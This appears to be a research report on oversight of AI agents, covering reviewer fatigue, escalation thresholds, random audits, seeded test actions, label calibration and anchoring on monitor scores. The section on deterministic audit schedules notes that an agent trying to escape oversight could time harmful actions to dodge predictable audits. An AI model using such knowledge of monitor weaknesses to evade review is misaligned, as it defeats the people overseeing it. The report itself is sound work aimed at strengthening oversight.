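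Much of the work on these loops uses simulation, because researchers need to know the labels that a deployed model would have hidden. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) simulates an "acceptance loop" in which a credit model approves some artificial applicants, learns whether they repay, adds them to its training data and retrains, 500 times. The researchers check each model's true performance on a separate sample that represents all applicants. *Iterated Algorithmic Bias in the Interactive Machine Learning Process* names the general case, where an algorithm chooses which items people label and then learns from those labels. This case is closer to an oversight log than lending is, because the labels are people's responses.

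Repeated training in a feedback loop can also change a language model's biases. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) tested this on three tasks and found that the loop increased one form of bias, preference bias, and reduced another, disparate bias. The researchers used a controlled setting because they had no access to user preference data from live products. Outside researchers studying agent monitors would probably face a similar obstacle.

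The evidence that retraining can hide a monitor's failures comes from mathematical proofs, simulations and lending data. None of these studies measured the loop in a deployed agent monitor. To measure it there, a company would need several successive monitors, the log from each, and reliable labels for the actions that later monitors stopped sending to reviewers.

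## Choosing which actions reviewers see

Without intervention, retraining narrows what reviewers see, but a developer can choose how to use reviewers' time. The developer can set how many actions the monitor escalates while the agent is working, and how many unreviewed actions people label afterwards as an audit sample. Both use the same limited reviewer time.

### When escalating more lets more harm through

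If reviewers never tired, escalating more actions could only stop more harm. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* works out what happens if they do tire. In this model, the catch rate *r* depends on ℓ, the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with capacity *C* stops every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a catch rate of 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward.

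Suppose an agent proposes 12 harmful actions in a session. One monitor escalates 25 actions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops all ten. The other two harmful actions get through because the monitor allowed them. A more cautious monitor escalates 100 actions, including all 12 harmful ones, spread evenly through the session. The reviewer's average catch rate falls to about 56%, so about five harmful actions get through.

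Turan ran the model on 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might propose, and labeled them by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The 83 actions that needed approval or blocking count as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and Turan varied the score at which the monitor escalated. A dangerous action could get through if the monitor allowed it or a tired reviewer approved it.

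| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than the best escalation rate did. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 made a bigger difference, cutting the danger let through at the best rate from 56% to 22%, while the best rate hardly changed. When Turan left out fatigue and counted the worst wrongly allowed actions as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

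Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and much of the table follows from that assumption. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through a queue of 125, the formula alone would give 61%, 52% and 36% in the last column, close to the reported figures. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

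The best rates in the table also can't be assumed to hold for a real log. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous, because the set was deliberately weighted toward hard cases. In a log where one action in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all extra escalations would be harmless actions that use up reviewers' attention. The labels are also one person's judgment. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

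The result depends on reviewers taking actions in the order they arrive. An extra escalation does harm by pushing later dangerous actions further down the queue. If reviewers worked from the highest-scored action down, extra low-scored actions would go to the end, where they could not affect earlier decisions. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so escalating every action would then let the fewest dangerous actions through. A live agent usually cannot wait while someone sorts its actions, but people who review a log afterwards can sort it first.

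The same reasoning gives a rough test for whether to escalate a single action. Suppose the reviewer now catches 80% of harmful actions, each review lowers that rate by two percentage points, and 20 more actions are about to reach the reviewer, 3% of them harmful. If one extra action is escalated first, the reviewer will miss an average of 20 × 2% × 3% = 0.012 more harmful actions among those 20. The reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the extra action if it is harmful, so escalating it reduces the expected number of missed harmful actions only if its chance of being harmful is above 0.012 / 80% = 1.5%. In the earlier example, the average unreviewed action had a 0.04% chance. A company using this test would have to replace the assumed two-point drop with its own measurement, for instance by planting test actions at different points in reviewers' sessions.

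### Adjusting to the reviewer's state

A fixed threshold escalates the same kinds of action whether the reviewer is fresh or exhausted. *Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning in which a system chooses whether a model or a human should decide each case. Most of its methods assume that the human's accuracy never changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), and Turan credits them with the idea of a reviewer who tires.

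Their method, FALCON, uses a performance curve with a warm-up before the decline. After *n* cases, the human's accuracy is:

- during the warm-up, *w*<sub>start</sub> + (*w*<sub>peak</sub> − *w*<sub>start</sub>) × (*n* / *n*<sub>peak</sub>)²
- after the peak, *w*<sub>low</sub> + (*w*<sub>peak</sub> − *w*<sub>low</sub>) / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*n* − *n*<sub>mid</sub>)</sup>)

Here *n*<sub>peak</sub> is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, *n*<sub>mid</sub> is the midpoint of the decline, and *k* sets the steepness of the decline. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten cases, falls to 85% by the 75th, and levels off near 70%.

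FALCON receives the current case and the number of cases the human has already handled, which rises by one with each deferral. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct decisions while keeping the human's share of the work within set limits. It can therefore learn to decide a case automatically so that the human is less tired when a harder one arrives.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing methods on image classification, scoring each by its accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between human and model. When the human stayed accurate throughout, FALCON scored 79.6 and the best alternative scored 78.8. With normal fatigue the scores were 76.9 and 73.1, and with rapid fatigue they were 72.4 and 67.4. Tracking workload therefore helped most when the human tired quickly. Every method had trained on the same fatigue pattern it faced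 in the test.

These tests used simulated humans, whose errors depended on workload but not on how difficult the image was. One test simulated these errors using a curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method from the fraud detection company Feedzai that sets a fixed limit on the number of cases each expert receives in a batch, such as a day's work. DeCCaF models an expert's chance of error as depending on the case but not on how many cases the expert has already handled. A solver assigns the whole batch at once to get as many correct decisions as it can within those limits. Unlike FALCON, DeCCaF weights errors by their cost, which matters when a missed fraud is much worse than a false alarm.

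The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random. A missed fraud in that scenario cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, and DeCCaF's predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. Agent oversight may resemble this scenario, since a deleted database can do far more harm than a needless prompt.

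Reviewers tire in different ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) therefore bases deferral on the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, without assuming a particular pattern of fatigue. When the expert has not handled the latest case, the system keeps the last known result. The method outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks. These experts were also simulated, although some followed the accuracy curves of real image annotators. Nine of those annotators became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions, despite having passed the dataset's attention checks.

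FALCON, DeCCaF and the method of Mou and colleagues all learn from cases with known right answers, which an oversight log does not contain. If a developer treated the reviewers' verdicts as the truth, reviewers would appear to make no mistakes, and the system could not detect fatigue and adjust for it. The developer would first need a set of actions with trustworthy labels.

### Why some labels need chance

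A monitor that escalates by score sends reviewers the actions that already look dangerous, whatever the escalation rate. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how selecting cases by score can prevent the selection rule from being corrected. In its simulation, a new bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank first lends to everyone above a cutoff credit score, then trains a model on the repayments and uses it to set a new lending rule. The new rule was essentially useless when the first cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, however many loans the bank had made.

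Granting a loan and escalating an action both produce a label, so a bank that starts too strict is like a monitor that escalates too little. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining may not help. Many learning algorithms change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If the bank's model is right about everyone who received a loan, the next model will refuse the same people, and the bank will never learn that some of them would have repaid.

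They propose an *exploring* policy, which satisfies positivity by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. These chances can differ, so the bank can lend to everyone above its cutoff and to only a few people below it.

Computer scientists have studied this one-sided feedback since 1992 under the name *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a version in which a packing plant worker wants to remove bad apples but can judge them only roughly by appearance. Tasting an apple reveals its quality but makes it impossible to sell. If nobody tastes it, its quality stays unknown. Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem, proposed tasting a random selection of the apples that the current rule would leave untasted.

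*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this idea to a system that gets labels from a cheap, unreliable source and an expensive expert. A classifier predicts when the two will disagree. When it predicts agreement, the system doesn't query the expert, so it can discover that the prediction was wrong only if it also makes some random checks. The researchers ran a separate sampling scheme for each possible answer from the cheap source because some answers were much more common than others. A developer could similarly sample file edits, shell commands and messages separately, so that rare types of action also get labels.

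When transactions are sampled at a constant rate, much of the reviewers' effort goes to transaction types that already have plenty of labels. Grant and Leslie study an alternative called Thompson sampling. For each decision, the algorithm randomly draws one set of risk estimates from those still plausible given the data, and acts as if that set were correct. When a transaction type has few labels, a wide range of risks is plausible, so some draws lead the algorithm to investigate it. As labels accumulate, the algorithm investigates harmless types less and less often.

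Grant and Leslie compare the losses from decisions made while learning with those of a decision-maker who knows the true risks from the start. They prove that the total extra loss grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on the total is a little more than ten times as high, so the extra loss per decision shrinks.

A developer may also want to know when sampling can stop. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyzes a lender deciding whether to lend to a group of similar applicants whose repayment rate is unknown. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy is a cutoff that starts lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Once the estimated repayment rate falls below the cutoff, the lender permanently stops lending to the group.

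Suppose the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 70% and estimates the rate at 67%, because two of three borrowers have repaid. The next loan will lose a little money on average. But if that borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75%, and the lender can expect to profit from every later loan to the group, so the next loan is worth the risk. If 200 of 300 borrowers have repaid, the estimate is the same, but one more repayment would barely change it. The lender should then stop lending to the group, unless it values future profits almost as much as present ones.

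Wei also found that a lender who cares only about average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of accepting an applicant, because the cost of learning becomes negligible when spread over endless decisions. Both results and the analysis of Thompson sampling assume that the repayment rate never changes. An upgrade can change how often an agent's actions are harmful, which gives a developer another reason to keep the chance of review above zero.

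Sampling doesn't have to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues note that a lender could explore by accepting every *n*th applicant. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) prove that any set of rules learnable with randomness in the apple tasting problem is also learnable without it, provided that one of the rules is always right. Learning without randomness leads to more mistakes, though, and the gap grows when even the best rule is sometimes wrong. If the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the worst case for a broad class of problems is about 2,000 mistakes for a randomized learner and 33,000 for a deterministic one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

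A fixed schedule also has practical weaknesses. If an agent repeats a ten-step routine, auditing every hundredth action always lands on the same step. An attacker, or an agent trying to escape oversight, could also time harmful actions to avoid the audits if it knew the schedule. Random selection prevents both problems as long as nobody can predict the draw.

### Auditing after the agent has acted

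Exploration is expensive for a bank because it has to make risky loans to get labels. An audit adds no such risk because people judge the actions from the stored record. The allowed actions have already run, and the audit doesn't run the blocked ones.

Random live escalations would interrupt users and place many harmless prompts ahead of dangerous ones in the reviewer's queue. Auditors can work later, in short sessions, and review the highest-scored actions first, before they tire. They may also see what an action led to, such as a missing file. This can help or mislead them, because a reckless command that happened to do no damage may look safe in hindsight. The main drawback is that auditors find harm too late to stop it, so their work can only improve later decisions.

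### What 1,000 audits can find

In the earlier example, the monitor allowed 98,000 actions, of which 40 were harmful. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 of the allowed actions at random and the auditors judge each one correctly. The sample contains 1,000 × 40 / 98,000 = 0.41 harmful actions on average, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it contains any. At 39 seconds per action, the median time volunteers took in an earlier experiment when they saw a full log, the audit takes about 11 hours.

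The auditors will most likely find nothing, which would be weak evidence of safety. If a share *h* of the actions is harmful, the chance that 1,000 random actions include no harmful ones is (1 − *h*)<sup>1,000</sup>. That chance is 5% when *h* is 0.3%, so a clean audit rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.3% would mean 294 harmful actions, seven times the true number. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40, the auditors would have to check about 7,100 actions, which would take about 76 hours.

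The monitor's scores can make the search more efficient. Suppose the 4,900 highest-scored unreviewed actions contain 20 of the 40 harmful ones. If all 1,000 audits came from this group, reviewers would find about four harmful actions, ten times as many as in a simple random sample. But the other 20 harmful actions are among the remaining 93,100, which reviewers would never see. The developer can divide the audits between the two groups instead.

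| Audits of the top 4,900 | Audits of the other 93,100 | Harmful actions found, on average | Weight of a top action | Weight of another action | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.4 | 98 | 98 | ±62 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 186 | ±62 |
| 800 | 200 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 466 | ±97 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | None | No estimate possible |

The top row divides the audits in proportion to group size, so it gives about the same results as a simple random sample.

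An action's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. If auditors check 500 of the top 4,900 actions, each has a 10.2% chance of selection and a weight of 9.8. Escalated actions have a weight of one because reviewers see all of them. Adding up the weights of the harmful actions in the sample gives an estimate of the total number of harmful actions that is right on average. The last column shows the standard deviation of that estimate when the true total is 40. Kilbertus and colleagues use the same method, called inverse propensity weighting, to learn a new lending policy from data that an exploring policy collected.

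An even split finds about five times as many harmful actions as a simple random sample and estimates the total equally well. Moving more audits to the top group finds more harmful actions to train on but worsens the estimate. None of these designs measures the total precisely, since even an error of ±62 is larger than the true total of 40.

Large weights also make training unstable. With the 800–200 split, the sample has a 96% chance of containing none of the 20 harmful actions in the lower group. If it contains one, that action adds 466 to the estimated total and counts as much in training as 466 escalated actions. The next monitor could therefore depend heavily on whether the sample included one action.

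*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of instability in the lending method of Kilbertus and colleagues. The same person could receive different decisions depending on the random starting point of training. Rateike and colleagues made training more stable by learning the general structure of the data from labeled and unlabeled cases together, which reduced the need for weights. Oversight logs contain plenty of unlabeled actions, but the researchers did not test the method on such logs. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum chance of selection in advance. If every action has at least a one-in-200 chance, no weight can exceed 200.

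Lower-scored actions need some chance of selection because the monitor may be wrong about them. Suppose an upgrade to the agent adds 500 harmful actions that the monitor scores as safe, placing them in the lower group. If all the audits come from the top group, the results will look the same as before. Auditing 500 random actions from the lower group gives a 94% chance of finding at least one harmful action, and auditing 200 gives a 67% chance.

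Developers need even fewer audits if they know where to look. In the retraining example, reviewers stopped seeing type B actions, and an upgrade then raised the number of harmful ones from 20 to 200 in every 700. Ten random audits of type B each month would find 0.3 harmful actions on average before the upgrade and about three after it. The chance of finding at least one in a month after the upgrade is 97%. It therefore makes sense to reserve some audits for new tools, new versions of the agent, and types of action that reviewers have recently stopped seeing.

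### Careless auditors waste the sample

These calculations assume that auditors are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 15% of harmful actions and wrongly deny 2% of harmless ones, like the reviewers in the example. About four of 1,000 actions from the top group are harmful, and the auditors would label an average of 0.6 of them unsafe. More than half the time, they would catch none of the four. They would also label about 20 harmless actions unsafe. The harmful actions they miss would enter the training data labeled as safe, each with a weight of 4.9.

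False denials would make the estimated total far too high. If auditors denied 2% of the harmless actions in a simple random sample, the weighted estimate would be close to 2,000 harmful actions in the log, about 50 times the true number. The developer can correct most of this error with little effort by having someone carefully recheck the 20 or so denials.

Missed harm takes more work to correct than false denials because it is hidden among about 980 approvals. Even if rechecking removed every false denial, finding no harm in a random sample of 1,000 actions would rule out only harm rates above about 2%, because the auditors would miss most harmful actions in the sample.

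Randomly chosen cases can help a developer compare auditors. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each expert some random cases, because a system that sends the hardest cases to its best expert will make that expert's record look worse. But the developer still needs reliable answers for the random cases to know who was right.

Auditing fewer actions carefully can catch more harmful ones than auditing many carelessly. In the top group, auditors with a 90% catch rate would recognize 0.7 harmful actions on average among 200 actions, compared with 0.6 among 1,000 for auditors with a 15% catch rate. The auditors reviewing 200 actions could spend five times as long on each in the same total hours. If time is short, a developer should therefore reduce the number of actions audited before reducing the time spent on each.

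## Getting more reliable labels from reviewers

A team can't measure reviewers' catch rate from ordinary traffic alone, but it can do so by planting actions whose right answer it already knows. Other methods are meant to raise the catch rate. They have been tested in trials, mostly in medicine, and some clearly failed.

### Seeded items

A seeded item is a test action with a known right answer, placed among real actions. If reviewers deny 15 of 100 harmful seeded items, their estimated catch rate is 15%. As in Anthropic's test, a seeded item must never run, even when a reviewer approves it.

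The 95% confidence interval narrows slowly as the team adds items:

| Harmful seeded items | Interval if reviewers deny 15% | Interval if reviewers deny 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% to 36% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 9% to 23% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 12% to 19% | 76% to 84% |

Twenty items are enough to distinguish a very poor group of reviewers from a good one, and about 100 give a usable estimate. Reviewers recognize some dangers better than others, so a team needs roughly 100 items for each type of action it wants to measure separately. Comparing individual reviewers takes about 100 items per reviewer.

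Adding all 100 harmful items to one log would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in normal work, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the earlier example, 60 of 2,000 escalated actions were harmful, or 3%. Adding 100 harmful items would raise that share to 7.6%, while adding ten to each of ten such logs would keep it near 3.5%.

The false denial rate is easier to measure, since nearly all real actions are harmless. Someone can carefully recheck the 48 denials in the example, find the 39 mistakes, and divide 39 by the roughly 1,940 harmless actions to get 2%. The team should still plant some harmless items, because if every planted item is harmful, a reviewer who suspects a plant can just deny it.

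Reviewers who recognize planted items as tests can inflate the estimated catch rate. If they recognize 30% of the harmful planted items and deny them all, but catch only 15% of the rest, the measured catch rate is 30% + 70% × 15% = 40.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Planting more items narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias. Reviewers may recognize a planted command because it is unrelated to the agent's task or because they have seen it before. To make this less likely, teams can adapt real incidents to the current project and show each one to a reviewer only once. They can also ask a few people to pick out the planted items from a mixed list. If those people do much better than chance, reviewers probably can too.

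Skill at a related task is a poor substitute for this measurement. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely than other developers to approve its actions without close review.

### More than one reviewer

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers is an obvious remedy for an unreliable one, but it can backfire. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show when this happens in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Their laboratory data come from 96 students who sorted images of white blood cells into blasts, which are cancerous, and other cells. Specialists had already established the right answers. The students knew how common blasts were in each block of images and got no feedback after the practice rounds.

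As blasts became rarer, the students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the images showed a blast, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. The researchers then drew seven judgments per image at random and took the majority answer. Voting reduced errors in most conditions, but it increased misses when 10% of the images showed a blast and false alarms when 90% did. Both of these error rates rose as the number of judgments grew from one to seven.

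If each reviewer is right with the same probability *p* and errors are independent, a majority vote of three reviewers is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. For reviewers who each catch 15% of harmful actions, a majority vote of three catches 6% and a majority vote of seven catches 1%.

A team with such reviewers would do better to treat an action as suspect if any reviewer denies it. Three independent reviewers who each catch 15% of harmful actions would together flag 39% of them, or about 23 of the 60 in the example instead of 9. They would also flag about 114 harmless actions instead of 39, so someone would have to recheck the flagged actions before they became labels. This approach takes three times as many reviews, and the gain disappears if all three reviewers miss a danger for the same reason, such as a prompt that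 doesn't mention it.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their labels are reliable either. Two independent reviewers with a 15% catch rate and a 2% false denial rate would agree on 95% of the 2,000 actions, mostly because both approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.02.

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at one children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did an independent one for only 36, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among doses that required a double check, the study found no significant association between double-checking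 and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. This may be because they chose those moments well, or because the nurses who did so were more careful in general. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that the difference was clinically important. According to the paper, a second check can also diffuse responsibility, since each person may rely on the other.

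The hospital study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell us much about whether independent review works. It does show that people working side by side rarely review independently. Independence is easier to enforce in software than on a ward, because software can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has answered.

### Feedback with more positives than real traffic

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Users again looked for blasts. The researchers wanted labels for two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were seeded images with known answers. The app showed users the right answer after each seeded image and awarded prizes based on their performance on these images.

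The researchers set blasts at either 20% or 50% of the seeded images and asked users for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Each of the four combinations had 67 to 75 participants, who each judged at least 200 images.

With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. With 50% blasts in the feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. The proportion of blasts among the images to be labeled was the same throughout, so changing the feedback was enough to change the labels.

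Two explanations fit this result. Users who see more blasts may come to expect them more often. They may also have responded to the scoring, because users who gave yes-or-no answers competed on accuracy. Someone who always answers "no" is right 80% of the time when 20% of the scored images show blasts, but only 50% of the time when half do, so "no" is the sensible answer when in doubt if blasts are rare. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, but a team that rewards reviewers for accuracy when harm is rare should expect them to approve when unsure.

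Extra false alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rarer. Suppose balanced feedback raised agent reviewers' catch rate from 15% to 30% and their false denial rate from 2% to 5%. In the example, they would deny 18 harmful actions instead of 9, and 97 harmless ones instead of 39. That is worthwhile if someone rechecks denials before training, but not if every denial interrupts a user's work.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of items with known labels: one that matches real traffic, for measuring performance, and one with more positives, for giving feedback. A team could use the second set in practice sessions to avoid planting many false alarms in live work. We don't know whether the effect would last beyond a session, because the experiment gave feedback throughout.

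### Probabilities in place of yes or no

A reviewer who thinks an action is 30% likely to be harmful will usually approve it, and the log records that approval the same way as one the reviewer was sure about. Asking for a probability preserves the doubt. To encourage honest answers, the experiment used a quadratic scoring rule, which penalizes the squared gap between the answer and the truth. A reviewer who believes the chance of harm is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.30 for answering 0%.

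Individuals missed about as many blasts when they gave probabilities as when they answered yes or no, if a probability above 50% counts as "blast". But when blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the average of nine people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the vote of nine people who answered yes or no.

People's probabilities can still be systematically too low. The researchers corrected them with this formula, where *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one:

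ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

The correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by α and adds β. Both numbers come from the seeded images, where the truth is known. Suppose α = 2 and β = 2, and the group's average for an image is 35%. The odds are 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54, and their logarithm is −0.62. Doubling that and adding 2 gives 0.76, or odds of 2.14 and a probability of 68%. An average of 10% becomes 8%, so the correction can change a "no" into a "yes" for some images without doing so for all of them.

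Applied to individuals and to groups, the same formula had opposite effects. These are the error rates with 20% blasts in the feedback:

| Source of the label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the group | About 9% | About 3% |

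Part of the problem for individuals was too little data. Someone who judged 200 images saw about 67 seeded ones, and only about 13 of those showed blasts. The 50% cutoff also matters, because when blasts are rare and a person can only partly distinguish them from non-blasts, an honest estimate will often stay below 50% even for a real blast.

Averaging honest estimates does not solve this, because an average does not reflect how separate pieces of evidence add up. If 20% of cells are blasts and three people, judging on independent evidence, each put the probability that a cell is a blast at 40%, the combined probability is 83%, but the average is still 40%. In one set of group labels from the experiment, about 75% of the images rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. The group correction removed this bias.

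The correction does not change the order in which a group ranks images, as long as α is positive. With α = 2 and β = 2, it has the same effect on yes-or-no labels as lowering the cutoff from 50% to 27%. It also produces a probability that a developer can use directly in training.

The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the true answers. The yes-or-no group labels missed 28% of blasts, and networks trained on them missed 24%, so the networks kept most of the labels' bias. Among networks trained on labels from the 20% condition, those trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. The networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so a model's scores still need checking even when its training labels have been corrected.

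A developer who copies this method must adjust for how common harmful actions are in the seeded set. If half the seeded actions are harmful but only 3% of real ones are, a β fitted to the seeded set is too high by about 3.5, assuming reviewers answer the same way in both settings. With that adjustment, the 35% in the example becomes 6% instead of 68%. The group version also needs several reviews of each action. Nine reviews for each of 2,000 actions would total 18,000, so most teams could do this only for an audit sample.

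Probabilities are informative only if reviewers have something to base them on. Hossain and colleagues, in their study of agent approvals, measured volunteers' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Volunteers who saw only a short description did not do much better than that, scoring 0.210. Those who saw the facts with the consequence explained scored 0.143, but they also rated the work as considerably more demanding.

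### Judging before seeing the monitor's score

A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may adopt it and so repeat the old monitor's mistakes in the new label. The effect can be large even for experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

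Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people to judge the guilt of defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI. In the case where the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

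The advantage disappeared once the first group saw the advice too. When asked to confirm or change the AI's verdict, 43.2% of them gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group. In a second experiment with 260 people, the groups barely differed at this stage, with 31.3% and 29.5% answering correctly on all three cases the AI got wrong.

Asking reviewers to judge first may achieve little for live protection if they can revise their answer after seeing the score. But the log can keep both answers, and the first can be used as the training label. Hiding the score can make reviewers less accurate when the monitor is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw correct advice before judging got both of the cases with that advice right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided. The second, larger experiment did not find this difference.

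Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they rely on a suggestion, such as a delay before it appears. Their 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, 27% of answers were correct with these designs, 8% with ordinary suggestions and 49% with no AI. Across all questions, the designs made almost no difference (57% correct compared with 56%).

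Requiring more effort from people does not reliably help them resist manipulation. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A well-timed warning cut the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed about as many as people who got no warning. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction for people who oversee agents and rotating them between tasks, but their position paper tests neither.

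If reviewers of agent actions see only escalated ones, they can infer that the monitor rated those actions as suspicious, even when the score is hidden. Mixing in randomly chosen actions that the monitor allowed would conceal this, and the same actions could serve as the audit sample.

### A record of what the reviewer opened

The software can record which files and logs a reviewer opened before deciding, and for how long. If a prompt asks to run a 300-word script and the reviewer approves it after two seconds without opening the script, the approval isn't evidence that the script is safe. The developer can leave that approval out of the training data or send the action to an auditor.

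This evidence is more useful for rejecting labels than for confirming them. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with AI recommendations, found that how intensively people verified the information affected the quality of their decisions. But slow reviews can still be wrong, as in the emissions study. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented check in a hospital may not have involved any independent thought. Reviewers who know the software records their clicks may also open files without reading them.

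Discarding unexamined approvals creates a new selection problem. Developers report looking more closely at requests that seem risky, so the remaining approvals will mostly be for actions that look dangerous. Routine-looking scripts may lose nearly all their labels. Auditing a random sample of the discarded approvals would restore some of those labels.

A team might also hold reviewers accountable for their verdicts. The DiagnosUs contests did this, in a sense, by tying prizes to performance on seeded images. Every group had this incentive, so the experiment did not test whether it helped.

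### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

In the blood cell experiments, each cell had a definite label that specialists had already settled, and labelers needed only the image to judge whether it was a blast. Agent oversight often lacks these advantages, because whether an agent's action is harmful can depend on what the user meant and how much risk they accept.

Disagreement is modest in published tests of agent safety. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. On average, two of them agreed about 89% of the time. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators had safety criteria written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 agent runs, or 97%. Those criteria probably helped, but a team cannot write them for a live action nobody anticipated. A team can realistically write rules for each common type of action instead.

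Benchmarks also tend to leave out the hardest cases. *AURA-Eval* dropped four samples because their scenarios were too ambiguous to judge, but a monitor in use still has to decide about such actions. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests phone-use agents, two experts could flag uncertain cases, and a third settled them. Reviewers of agent actions could also be allowed to flag uncertain cases, so that the log records their doubt instead of an approval.

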